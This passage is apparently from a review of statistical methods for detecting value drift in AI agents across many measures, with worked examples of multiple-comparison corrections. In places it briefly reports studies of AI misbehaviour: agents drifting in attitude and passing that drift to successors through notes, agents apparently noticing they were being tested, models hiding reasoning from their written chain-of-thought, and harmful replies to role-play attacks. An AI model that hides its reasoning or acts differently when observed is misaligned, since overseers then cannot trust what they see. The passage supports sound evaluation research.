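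In a smaller experiment, a consistent pattern rested on little evidence. Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from 82 agents and found that strict drift rose slightly in all three models, to 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%. That is three, four and seven agents, compared with about two, three and five at the original rates. The total difference is about four agents, which is well within the range of chance.

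In the same experiment, GPT-4o's strict faithfulness rose from 44.2% to 71%. That is too large a difference to be due to chance, but the choice of agents may explain part of it. The researchers chose the 82 agents to cover all combinations of values evenly, while the full sample had more agents with balanced profiles, and faithfulness depended strongly on the assigned profile. Running the same 82 agents with and without demographic details would be a fairer comparison.

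### Ranking 56 values

Liu and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's values respond to those of its peers. An agent saw answers from five other agents, some of them instructed to endorse or reject a particular value as strongly as possible. It then answered ten yes-or-no questions about that value, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. They defined susceptibility as the slope of the line relating the agent's score to the average score of the answers it had seen. At a slope of 0.5, the agent's score rises by one point when its peers' average rises by two.

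Averaged over all 56 values, susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Each average draws on 560 questions, so the difference between these two models is unlikely to result from the researchers' choice of which slopes to highlight. Smaller differences, such as that between GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.45) and GPT-4o (0.41), need error bars. The slopes also measure an immediate response to other agents' answers, which could be imitation and may not last beyond the conversation.

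Chance could more easily distort the ranking of individual values. The average slope for Qwen3-8B, the study's main model, was 0.56. If all 56 values had that true slope and each estimate had a standard error of 0.10, the highest and lowest estimates would typically be about 0.79 and 0.33, so a ranking would appear to show large differences where none existed. The three slopes that Liu and colleagues selected for a later experiment were 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. Some of that spread would be real if the standard error were 0.10, but a standard error of 0.18 could account for almost all of it.

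Their explanation of the ranking also needs a new test. They conclude that widely shared values resist influence while values that depend on social context do not. Their examples of resistant values are social power, true friendship and self-discipline, and their examples of susceptible ones include being influential and preserving one's public image. But social power is not obviously a more widely shared value than being influential. With 56 values, it is easy to find a theme that fits the top and bottom of a list. A much stronger test would ask people to classify the values before seeing any slopes, and then use new questions.

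The later experiment provides some support. Liu and colleagues connected agents in successive layers and disturbed only the first layer. The disturbance persisted longest for the value with a slope of 0.98 and faded quickly for the one with a slope of 0.28. The prediction could have failed, but three values would fall in the right order by chance one time in six.

### Notes left for later agents

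Imas and colleagues also ran a follow-up experiment that comes closer to studying lasting drift. After working under the different conditions, agents wrote a short note for a future version of themselves. New agents received these notes and did only the easy version of the work. On average, new agents given notes from agents that had done repetitive work showed a similar shift in attitudes, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics.

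The researchers were looking for an effect in a specific direction because of the earlier result, so the follow-up was less of an open search. But it had only 320 sessions, and the researchers call it preliminary. If half of the sessions produced notes and half used them, there would be 80 readers of each kind of note. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.44 across all models combined. For the same chance in one of three models, the effect would have to be nearly d = 0.8. If several agents read the same note, the effective sample would be smaller.

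The study seems to have appeared only as a blog post, with no mention of a preregistration. According to ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026), Hall is running further, more controlled studies because agents sometimes seemed to know they were being tested. If Hall specifies in advance that repetitive work is the condition of interest and system legitimacy the attitude of interest, three models will require three main tests instead of 72.

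## Which corrections limit false findings, and what do they cost?

Researchers who must run many tests can limit false findings by requiring stronger evidence from each one. They need to decide which tests to correct together, called a family, and which kind of error to limit. In the running example, the family is the sixty comparisons between the agents with memory and the reference arm.

### Two error rates

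The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. Without a correction, it is about 95% for sixty independent, unaffected measures. Reducing it to 5% suits a claim that one error could leave unsupported, such as "this agent drifted on something", which may rest on a single measure that changed by chance.

The false discovery rate is the share of a study's findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study. The share counts as zero when there are no findings. Controlling this rate suits the claim "most of these listed changes are real". Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed it for cases where a few errors do little harm, such as screening chemicals for possible drugs. They recommend familywise control when one error could spoil the conclusion, as when doctors test several new treatments and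 adopt one that beat the standard treatment.

If memory changed nothing, every finding is false. The share of false findings is then zero if a study reports none and one if it reports any, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5% therefore also keeps the chance of reporting drift in an unchanged agent at 5%. The two rates differ when some measures have really drifted. A study with nineteen real findings and one false one counts as a failure under the familywise rate, but only 5% of its findings are false.

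### Sixty tests and four corrections

Suppose ten of the sixty tests have p-values below 0.05. The table lists them with the threshold each correction sets at that rank. Bold marks the p-values that researchers would count as drift under each method.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | **0.00083** | **0.00083** | **0.00083** | 0.00018 |
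| 2 | 0.0006 | **0.00083** | **0.00085** | **0.00167** | 0.00036 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00083 | 0.00086 | **0.00250** | 0.00053 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | **0.00333** | 0.00071 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00083 | 0.00089 | **0.00417** | 0.00089 |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.00083 | 0.00091 | 0.00500 | 0.00107 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.00083 | 0.00093 | 0.00583 | 0.00125 |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.00083 | 0.00094 | 0.00667 | 0.00142 |
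| 9 | 0.032 | 0.00083 | 0.00096 | 0.00750 | 0.00160 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.00083 | 0.00098 | 0.00833 | 0.00178 |
| Drifts declared | 10 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. Two p-values are below that threshold. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is at most 60 × (0.05/60) = 0.05. This is true however the measures are correlated, so the correction needs only valid p-values.

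Holm's method relaxes the threshold as findings accumulate. Researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, the next with 0.05/58, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can relax because once one measure has really drifted, at most 59 can be unaffected. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni under the same assumptions and never finds fewer drifts, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. However, the gain is tiny when few measures have really drifted. Here the third p-value, 0.0013, is above the threshold of 0.00086, so Holm's method also yields two drifts.

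The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply each rank by 0.05/60 to get its threshold. They then find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and declare drift at that rank and every lower one, even if some of the lower ranks have p-values above their own thresholds. The fifth p-value, 0.0040, is below its threshold of 0.00417, and all later ones are above theirs, so they declare five drifts. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0036, above its threshold of 0.00333, it would still count as drift because the fifth is below its threshold.

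Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure amounts to choosing the highest cut-off at which chance could account for no more than 5% of the findings. With a cut-off of 0.0040, chance would produce at most 60 × 0.0040 = 0.24 false drifts on average, which is 4.8% of the five findings. With a cut-off of 0.0090, it would produce up to 0.54, or 9% of six findings, and with 0.046, up to 2.76, or 28% of ten.

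### When measures depend on one another

The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure covers independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence. This condition requires, roughly, that a higher result on an unaffected measure never makes high results on the other measures less likely. They argue that clinical trials often meet it when the tests look for change in one direction, because a patient's general condition pushes many outcomes the same way. An agent's general tone could similarly push many of its questionnaire answers the same way.

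Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works for any other kind of dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 4.68 for sixty tests. This is equivalent to running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at about 1.1% instead of 5%. The smallest p-value, 0.0002, is then above its threshold of 0.00018, and none of the five drifts remains significant.

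A drift battery doesn't quite meet the condition for the less strict procedure. Researchers usually test for change in either direction, and the theorem covers such tests only under stronger assumptions. Scoring each value relative to the agent's own average also makes the value scores negatively correlated. With twenty values and otherwise unrelated answers, the average correlation would be about −0.05.

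Such weak negative correlations probably do little harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli call their adjustment "very often unneeded" and cite simulations in which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controlled the false discovery rate for comparisons between every pair of groups, which the theorem also doesn't cover. Researchers could reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg for the main list and mark any drifts that also survive the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli adjustment, though none would in the worked example.

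### What a 5% false discovery rate does not guarantee

A 5% limit on the false discovery rate applies to the average share of false findings over repetitions of the study. In a single study that reports five drifts, the false share can be 0%, 20%, 40% or more, but never 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure can control the share in each study, because if nothing has drifted, a single finding makes the share 100%. Correlated measures make the share vary more from study to study, because their false drifts tend to occur together.

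Suppose a laboratory runs twenty studies, each testing a different kind of memory, and keeps the false discovery rate at 5% in each. If none of the kinds of memory has any effect, on average nineteen studies will report no drift and one will falsely report some. If the laboratory publishes only that one, every finding readers see will be false, even though the correction worked as intended.

The procedure also can't show which findings are false. A p-value of 0.0002 is stronger evidence than one of 0.0040, but both appear on the same list. The 5% limit doesn't apply to a part of the list that researchers pick out afterwards. If memory really changed fifteen persona traits and no refusal rates, the list could be about 95% accurate while every refusal finding on it was false. A researcher who put the most alarming item in the paper's title would need stronger evidence for that item alone.

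Some methods limit the probability that more than a set share of findings, such as 10%, are false. With fewer than ten findings, a single false one exceeds that share, so the requirement is as strict as limiting the probability of any false finding.

### Permuting whole agents

Bonferroni and Holm limit false findings however the measures are correlated, which makes them stricter than necessary when measures overlap. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described an alternative, the max-T method, in their 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*. It uses the data to estimate how large the biggest of many test statistics would be if nothing had changed.

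In the running example, it would work like this:

1. For each of the sixty measures, calculate a t-statistic, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. Ignore its sign.
2. Shuffle the labels "memory" and "reference" among the eighty agents, keeping each agent's sixty change scores together.
3. Recalculate all sixty t-statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
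5. For the measure with the largest real t-statistic, the adjusted p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose largest t-statistic is at least as big.
6. Remove that measure and repeat the comparison for the next largest, using the maximum over the remaining 59, and so on. An adjusted p-value may never be smaller than the one before it.

The researchers declare drift wherever the adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. According to the documentation for *mt.maxT*, an R function that implements it, the method controls the familywise error rate in the strong sense, meaning that the control holds no matter which measures have really changed.

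The shuffles keep each agent's scores together, which preserves the correlations between measures. Overlapping measures, such as empathy and mindfulness, therefore create fewer separate opportunities for a large difference to arise by chance. If every pair of measures had a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off for the smallest p-value would be about 0.0015 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00083. The third p-value in the worked example, 0.0013, would then count as a drift, bringing the total to three. Shuffling each measure separately would remove this advantage. Shuffling individual responses would be worse, because it would bring back pseudoreplication.

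The method assumes that if memory has no effect, an agent's set of scores is equally likely to turn up in either arm. Random assignment makes this plausible. The assumption would fail if memory made scores more variable without changing their average, though arms of equal size limit the resulting error. The step-down stage also assumes that a real drift in one measure does not change the joint distribution of the test statistics for the unaffected measures.

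If agents work in teams, researchers should shuffle whole teams in a permutation test. Ten teams, five in each arm, can be arranged in only 252 ways. Swapping the two arms gives differences of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. No single measure could then meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00083, however large the drift. The max-T method could still give a significant result, because its adjusted p-value has to reach only 0.05.

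### The cost in missed drifts

Every correction makes real drifts harder to find. With forty agents per arm, the Bonferroni threshold cuts the chance of detecting a drift of half a standard deviation from about 60% to about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 143 agents per arm, compared with 64 without the correction.

In the earlier case of ten real drifts among sixty measures, uncorrected testing found about six real drifts, along with 2.5 false ones. If the measures are independent, Bonferroni finds about one real drift and Benjamini-Hochberg about two. False drifts become rare, with roughly one in every 24 studies under Bonferroni and one in every seven under Benjamini-Hochberg. In a study this small, either correction misses most of the real changes, so a measure's absence from a short list of detected drifts is only weak evidence that it stayed the same.

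The advantage of controlling the false discovery rate grows with the number of real effects. Benjamini and Hochberg simulated families of 4 to 64 independent tests, with 20,000 repetitions for each setting. With four tests, two of them on real effects, average power was 62% with Bonferroni and 70% with their procedure. With 32 tests, all on real effects of varying size, the figures were 42% and 65%.

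The choice of correction can change which results count as significant. A trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients included fifteen comparisons of deaths and other events after treatment. Nine had p-values below 0.05, including lower mortality (p = 0.0095). Under the Bonferroni correction, three of the nine would remain significant, but mortality would not. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, four would remain significant, including mortality.

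Benjamini and Yekutieli give an example closer to a drift battery, a study of children with low-level lead exposure that used 35 measures of behaviour, intelligence and language processing. Two harmful effects remained significant under a familywise method, and nine did under Benjamini-Hochberg. Both results can be right because the methods control different kinds of error. The two effects have strong individual support, and most of the nine are probably real.

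Stricter thresholds also inflate the estimated size of the drifts that pass them. On the security scale, a difference between the arms must reach about 0.31 points to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 0.18 without one. If the true difference is 0.20 points, the estimates that pass the stricter threshold will average about 0.35. Researchers can reduce this distortion by reporting the estimate and its interval for every measure, significant or not. For the observed difference of 0.20 points, the Bonferroni-adjusted interval runs from −0.11 to 0.51, so the data are compatible with a small fall, no change or a large rise.

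### Simulations of small AI evaluations

Arawjo tested ten corrections while building evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 groups, such as models or prompts, all tested on the same 15 to 1,000 items. Each setting had 500 runs. In some settings the groups were identical, and in others they differed by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. Power was the share of runs in which the truly best group differed significantly from every other group.

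The table gives averages over all settings for six of the methods. Shaffer's method is a version of Holm's for pairwise comparisons. Romano-Wolf resembles the step-down max-T method but resamples the data instead of permuting labels.

| Method | Any false finding, scores from 0 to 1 | Power, scores from 0 to 1 | Any false finding, yes/no results | Power, yes/no results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
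| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.9% | 41.6% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The familywise methods differ in power by only about two percentage points, so choosing among them matters less than choosing which error rate to control. Benjamini-Hochberg adds about four more points of power. Its rate of false findings was low in simulations where no groups differed, a case in which it also controls the familywise error rate, but the rate would be higher if some groups really differed.

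Small samples of yes/no results are the hardest case. With fifteen items, Holm's method produced a false finding in only 0.2% of runs, far below the permitted 5%, so it lost power by being stricter than necessary. Westfall-Young exceeded the limit at fifty items, with 6.9%, as did Romano-Wolf on real benchmark results with ten items, with 7.8%. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for thirty or more items, and Shaffer's method for fewer items or whenever a group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Refusal categories can easily have fewer than five such cases, since an agent may refuse nearly every request.

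These simulations compare many groups on one measure, while a drift battery compares two groups on many measures. The warning about rare outcomes should still apply, but the power figures will not.

### Comparing several models

Shaffer's method uses the logical links between comparisons of models. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so among three models, one real difference leaves at most one pair that could still be equal. After the first finding, Shaffer's method therefore tests the remaining pairs at 0.05, while Holm's method tests the next one at 0.05/2.

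Another approach starts with a single test of whether any models differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between models with the spread that remains after accounting for each question's difficulty. In its simulation of four equally good models, this test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time. Bonferroni correction lowered the chance of at least one false positive among the pairwise tests from about 19% to 4.2%. The overall test can't identify which models differ, and one very different model is enough to make it significant, so the pairwise tests that follow still need a correction.

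The same paper compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm. One of those three was no longer significant under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. A result that close to the threshold is still some evidence of a difference, but not strong evidence.

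Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on another statistics package, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, 33 differences were clear, but three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Judging from the published scores, the uncorrected p-values for those three were probably about 0.02 to 0.03. If so, Benjamini-Hochberg would have declared all 36 pairs different, because even the largest p-value was below 0.05. That result could be acceptable for checking whether the ranking is broadly right, but not for choosing between two neighbouring models.

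Chandrahas had only each model's total score, so had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Comparing their answers question by question would probably have been more sensitive and might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

### Why no correction can repair an invalid p-value

All these corrections assume that an unaffected measure produces a p-value below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, below 0.001 at most 0.1% of the time, and so on. If the p-values are too small, a stricter threshold removes only some of the excess false findings.

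Pseudoreplication can make the Bonferroni correction fail badly. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1 between an agent's responses, the calculated standard error was too small by a factor of 2.4. The Bonferroni threshold of 3.34 calculated standard errors is therefore only 1.38 true ones. An unaffected measure exceeds that threshold by chance about 17% of the time, so sixty such measures would still produce about ten false drifts after the correction, when the analyst expects 0.05. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the chance of at least one false drift would be about 31% if the measures were independent.

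Biased grading can also produce false findings that a correction for multiple comparisons doesn't remove. Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI models then graded the essays, and their average score agreed fairly well with human scores (weighted kappa = 0.66). A test on the AI scores nevertheless found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after a Holm correction, one with a p-value of 0.0003. The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and Holm's method cannot detect that bias.

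Arawjo corrected the models' scores before correcting for multiple tests. The correction used human scores for thirty randomly chosen essays per topic to estimate the models' errors, and the test included the uncertainty of that estimate. The overall p-value rose to 0.31, and no pair of topics differed significantly. Across 300 random selections of essays to score by hand, the overall test was significant 5.0% of the time.

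## Should dozens of measures be tested one by one?

The significance threshold in a multiple-comparisons correction depends on which tests researchers group together, and several groupings are usually defensible. Researchers can also run fewer tests by combining related measures into one score or by first testing whether anything changed at all. Each option makes some kinds of drift easier to detect and others harder.

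### How the choice of family changes the result

In the worked example, ten of the sixty measures had p-values below 0.05, and five of those counted as drift under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The table divides the ten p-values among the three parts of the battery and compares the results of treating all sixty measures as one family with those of treating each part as its own family.

| Part of the battery | p-values below 0.05 | Drifts with one family | Drifts with three families |
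|---|---|---|---|
| 15 persona traits | 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0013, 0.0090, 0.014 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 values | 0.0031, 0.021, 0.032 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 refusal categories | 0.0040, 0.046 | 1 | 0 |

Both analyses find five drifts, but the lists differ. Using three families adds two persona traits and removes the value and the refusal category. The procedure's threshold relaxes as strong results accumulate in a family, so when all the measures are in a single family, the strong trait results make it easier for weaker results on other measures to count as drift.

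In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models not to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. They corrected all 166 of their tests as one family, and 77 remained significant. Because so many results were strong, the cut-off was p ≤ 0.0228, which a result with p = 0.02 would pass. The same result would have failed as the only strong one in a separate family of ten tests, where the threshold would have been 0.005. They used one family because the false discovery rate is a property of all the comparisons a paper reports. This approach suits the claim that most of the paper's improvements are real, but it doesn't guarantee the same for any single experiment.

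Different kinds of tests pooled in one list can have very different results. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (2026), a study of whether AI models can spot harmful words drawn in text characters, pools 763 tests, of which 103 are significant after correction. Of the 62 tests for a trend with image resolution, 59.7% are significant, compared with 4.7% of the 640 comparisons between languages. If the researchers used the usual 5% limit, the cut-off for significance was about 0.0068. Chance could then account for up to 4.3 of the 30 significant language comparisons (14%), but only 0.4 of the 37 significant trends (1%). The paper rightly advises readers to interpret each kind of test separately.

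Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, group tests "by their claims, not by convenience". Sixteen results bear on their main claim, that models show signs of reasoning they don't write down. Seven were significant before a Holm correction and six after it. A separate family of 24 tests checks whether the main result holds when one of its components is removed. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of what compressed language models forget about rare words, controls different error rates for different sets of tests. It applies Holm's method to nine interactions specified in advance, and eight remain significant. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to a broad set of comparisons, which reduces the number of significant results from 127 to 95.

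The boundary of a family of tests is harder to draw when researchers notice a pattern after seeing the results. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice under Chilean names that signal high or low social status. They corrected for multiple tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across the nine subject areas, three models and different measures of style and quality. Twelve measures would make up to 324 tests of status, with about 16 false findings on average. The differences were most consistent in employment advice, but any of the nine areas could have stood out, so all nine belong in the family for that claim. Abeliuk and colleagues accordingly call the pattern descriptive.

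By the same rule, all sixty measures in the running example belong in the family for the claim "memory changed something", because any of them could have supported it. The family for "memory weakened refusals" includes only the 25 refusal categories, if the researchers chose that claim before seeing the results.

### Combining measures into one score

A summary index replaces many tests with one. The economist Michael Anderson set out a widely used version in *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (2008), a re-analysis of three preschool programmes. He advises researchers to combine their measures or to report both adjusted and unadjusted p-values.

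To build an index of refusals, researchers would take each agent's change in each category, subtract the reference arm's average change and divide by that arm's standard deviation. They would reverse signs where necessary, so that a higher score always means fewer refusals, and average the 25 results.

Averaging the measures into one index removes much of the noise. If m standardised measures have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m. With 25 categories and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.232 and the standard deviation is 0.48. If memory weakened refusals by 0.3 standard deviations in every category, the index would shift by 0.3/0.48, or 0.62 of its own standard deviations. A study with forty agents per arm would detect that shift 78% of the time. It would detect the change in a given category 26% of the time without a correction, and about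 4% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests.

The gain disappears if only one category changes. Suppose memory raised agents' willingness to help with weapons by a full standard deviation and affected nothing else. The index would move by only 0.08 of its own standard deviation. A test of the index would detect this about 6% of the time, while separate Bonferroni-corrected tests would detect the change in the weapons category 89% of the time.

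Opposite changes can also cancel out when measures are averaged. In the employment advice that Abeliuk and colleagues studied, GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status names (d = 0.48) and Qwen-2.5 with low-status names (d = −0.37). Each difference had a p-value below 0.001, yet their average is only about 0.06. The way value scales are scored can also cause cancellation. When researchers express each value relative to the agent's own average, the agent's twenty scores sum to about zero, so an index of all twenty would hardly move however the agent's values changed. Researchers would have to choose a contrast instead, such as security and conformity minus independence.

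A simple average also gives more weight to whatever the battery measures most often. Anderson's version corrects this by weighting the measures according to the inverse of their covariance matrix:

index = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹z) / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here z is the list of standardised scores, Σ is their covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones. If empathy and mindfulness had a correlation of 0.8 and refusals were unrelated to both, refusals would get 47% of the weight instead of a third. But the method needs a good estimate of Σ. A covariance matrix for sixty measures can't be inverted if it is estimated from only forty reference agents, so the method is practical only for small groups of measures.

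### What the Assistant Axis would miss

Researchers can also derive a summary score from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In all three models, the direction along which the roles varied most had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The paper defines the Assistant Axis, a closely related direction, as the average activation in the model's default character minus the average over the roles. A reply's position on this axis is a single number, which can serve as the summary score.

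After a model took on a role, that number correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then gave harmful answers to harmful questions. When Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below a typical level on the axis, harmful replies to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60%, with little effect on the models' other abilities. To test the claim that memory pulls agents out of their usual character, researchers could run one test of this score instead of fifteen tests of persona traits.

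Measuring only distance from the default assistant would miss much of value drift. Its correlations with harmful replies leave at least 73% of the variation in those replies unexplained. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. An agent could also remain a calm and helpful consultant while coming to favour its employer over the public. Other directions matter too, since the researchers needed 4 to 19 components to account for 70% of the variation between roles.

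Some changes along the axis may also be temporary. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). In one conversation, a model playing an insider-trading broker moved back towards its default character when the user asked ordinary how-to questions. A drift study would therefore have to compare replies to identical neutral questions before and after the four weeks. It would also need access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give for their closed models.

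### Testing whether anything changed

A global test asks whether the two arms differ on any measure, without committing to a direction. One version squares the sixty t-statistics and adds them up:

T = t₁² + t₂² + … + t₆₀²

Researchers then get a p-value by shuffling whole agents between the arms, as in the max-T method. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling.

A global test works best when many measures drift a little. If ten of sixty independent measures drifted by half a standard deviation, the global test would detect a difference about 95% of the time with forty agents per arm, while Bonferroni-corrected tests would identify about one of the ten. If a single measure drifted by a full standard deviation, the global test would detect it only about half the time, because the noise in the other 59 would obscure it. Bonferroni-corrected tests would detect that drift 83% of the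 time.

Overlapping measures also cause trouble here, because a sum of squares counts their shared movement repeatedly. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with a distance based on six features of a model's output. They checked their result with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, and their main conclusions held. The squared Mahalanobis distance is dᵀS⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the arms and S is a covariance matrix. To make the matrix stable enough to invert, they mixed their estimated correlation matrix with one in which all correlations are zero.

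Distances also ignore the direction of change, so random variation alone makes them greater than zero. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared 412 human authors with language models writing on matched topics. It averaged twenty features of personality, sentiment and style for each year and added up the distances between successive years. Human authors had the larger total in 76% to 97% of pairs when the models had no access to their earlier writing. But the academic part of the data has 500 abstracts by 100 authors over five years, or about one per author per year, so ordinary variety between abstracts could account for much of the distance.

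A significant global test shows only that something differs between the arms, not which measures changed.

### Testing groups before single values

Hierarchical testing first tests groups of measures, then tests individual measures only in the groups that show a change. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend it for future audits, citing the approach that Yekutieli (2008) introduced in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*.

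In the running example, researchers could divide the battery into twelve groups of five related measures. They would calculate one p-value per group, apply Benjamini-Hochberg to those twelve p-values, and then apply it again within each group that passed. In those groups, the smallest of the five p-values would need to be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, compared with 0.05/60 = 0.00083 if they tested all sixty measures together.

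This also protects claims about whole groups, whereas a pooled list can be 95% accurate even if every refusal finding on it is false.

The procedure depends on a good test for each group. Abeliuk and colleagues found mostly small, non-significant differences when they averaged over all nine subject areas, but clear differences in employment. If they had tested the overall average first, they would have stopped before reaching employment. A sum of squares would have been a better first test because it responds to a change in any area, in either direction, though it can still miss one small change among many unaffected measures.

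The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. *Hypotheses on a tree* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, says Yekutieli's method relies on "very strong independence assumptions". A drift study would violate them because the group's p-value and the single p-values come from the same answers. A 5% limit within each group also does not keep the rate at 5% over all the groups that pass. A common remedy is to multiply the second-stage limit by the share of groups that passed. If three of twelve groups pass, the limit falls from 5% to 1.25%, and the smallest p-value in a group must be at most 0.0025. That is still three times the threshold for the smallest of sixty p-values.

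### Shrinking noisy estimates

In a 2012 article, the statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued that researchers usually don't need to worry about multiple comparisons if they use a multilevel model. Such a model estimates all the changes together and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the data are noisy. This makes exaggerated estimates smaller, whereas a Bonferroni correction leaves them unchanged and widens their intervals.

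Suppose the true differences between the arms vary around an average μ with variance τ², and each estimate has a sampling variance of s². The model replaces each estimate with

μ + w × (estimate − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

On the security scale, the difference between the arms had a standard error of about 0.09 points, so s² is 0.008. If all sixty measures are equally noisy and their estimated differences average about zero with a variance of 0.012, then τ² is 0.012 − 0.008 = 0.004 and w is one third.

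| Measure | Estimate | After shrinkage | 95% interval after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Security | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| A trait that fell | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 |

The change in security counted as drift when researchers tested it alone, but its interval now includes zero. The spread of all sixty estimates determines how much the security estimate shrinks. If their variance were 0.040, most of the spread would be real, w would be 0.8, and the security estimate would fall only to 0.16. If their variance were 0.008, noise could explain all of the spread, and every estimate would shrink to the average.

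The model can badly understate a rare change. If one refusal category had a true shift of 0.40 points and nothing else changed, τ² would be only about 0.0027 and w about 0.25, so the model would shrink an accurate estimate of 0.40 to about 0.10. Researchers can limit this by using a model that allows for occasional large changes and by shrinking refusal categories towards one another instead of towards unrelated traits. The simple formula also assumes independent errors, so when chance moves overlapping measures together, the model shrinks them towards a false average.

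### Rothman's case against routine adjustment

Some researchers reject routine corrections. In a 1990 article, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that corrections assume, implausibly, that chance explains every association in the data. Corrections also reduce false findings only by increasing missed ones, and he thought scientists should be willing to pursue leads that may turn out to be wrong. It is also odd for evidence that agents care more about security to become weaker because the researchers asked about honesty too.

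*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, uses 20,000 simulated studies of a school app that improves three of twenty outcomes to show that correcting for multiple comparisons can miss real effects. Uncorrected tests found an average of 2.43 of the three improvements, while tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction found 1.54. But 58% of the uncorrected studies reported at least one false effect, compared with 11% of the corrected ones.

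*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models explain rare faults, follows a policy close to Rothman's. It reports 18 tests without a correction and gives an effect size and standard error for each result. If none of the effects were real, an average of 0.9 tests would still be significant. Readers can allow for this because they can see all 18 tests, but they couldn't if a summary mentioned only the significant ones. The paper also discloses that two tests were repeated on more data after borderline results, with p-values of 0.061 and 0.122.

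One reply to Rothman is that common corrections such as Bonferroni and Holm do not assume that chance explains everything. They limit false findings however many of the effects are real. A second reply is that the other 59 measures matter if the researchers report security because it moved most, since the largest of sixty estimates is usually exaggerated. If the researchers would have reported security anyway, the other measures don't alter the evidence about it.

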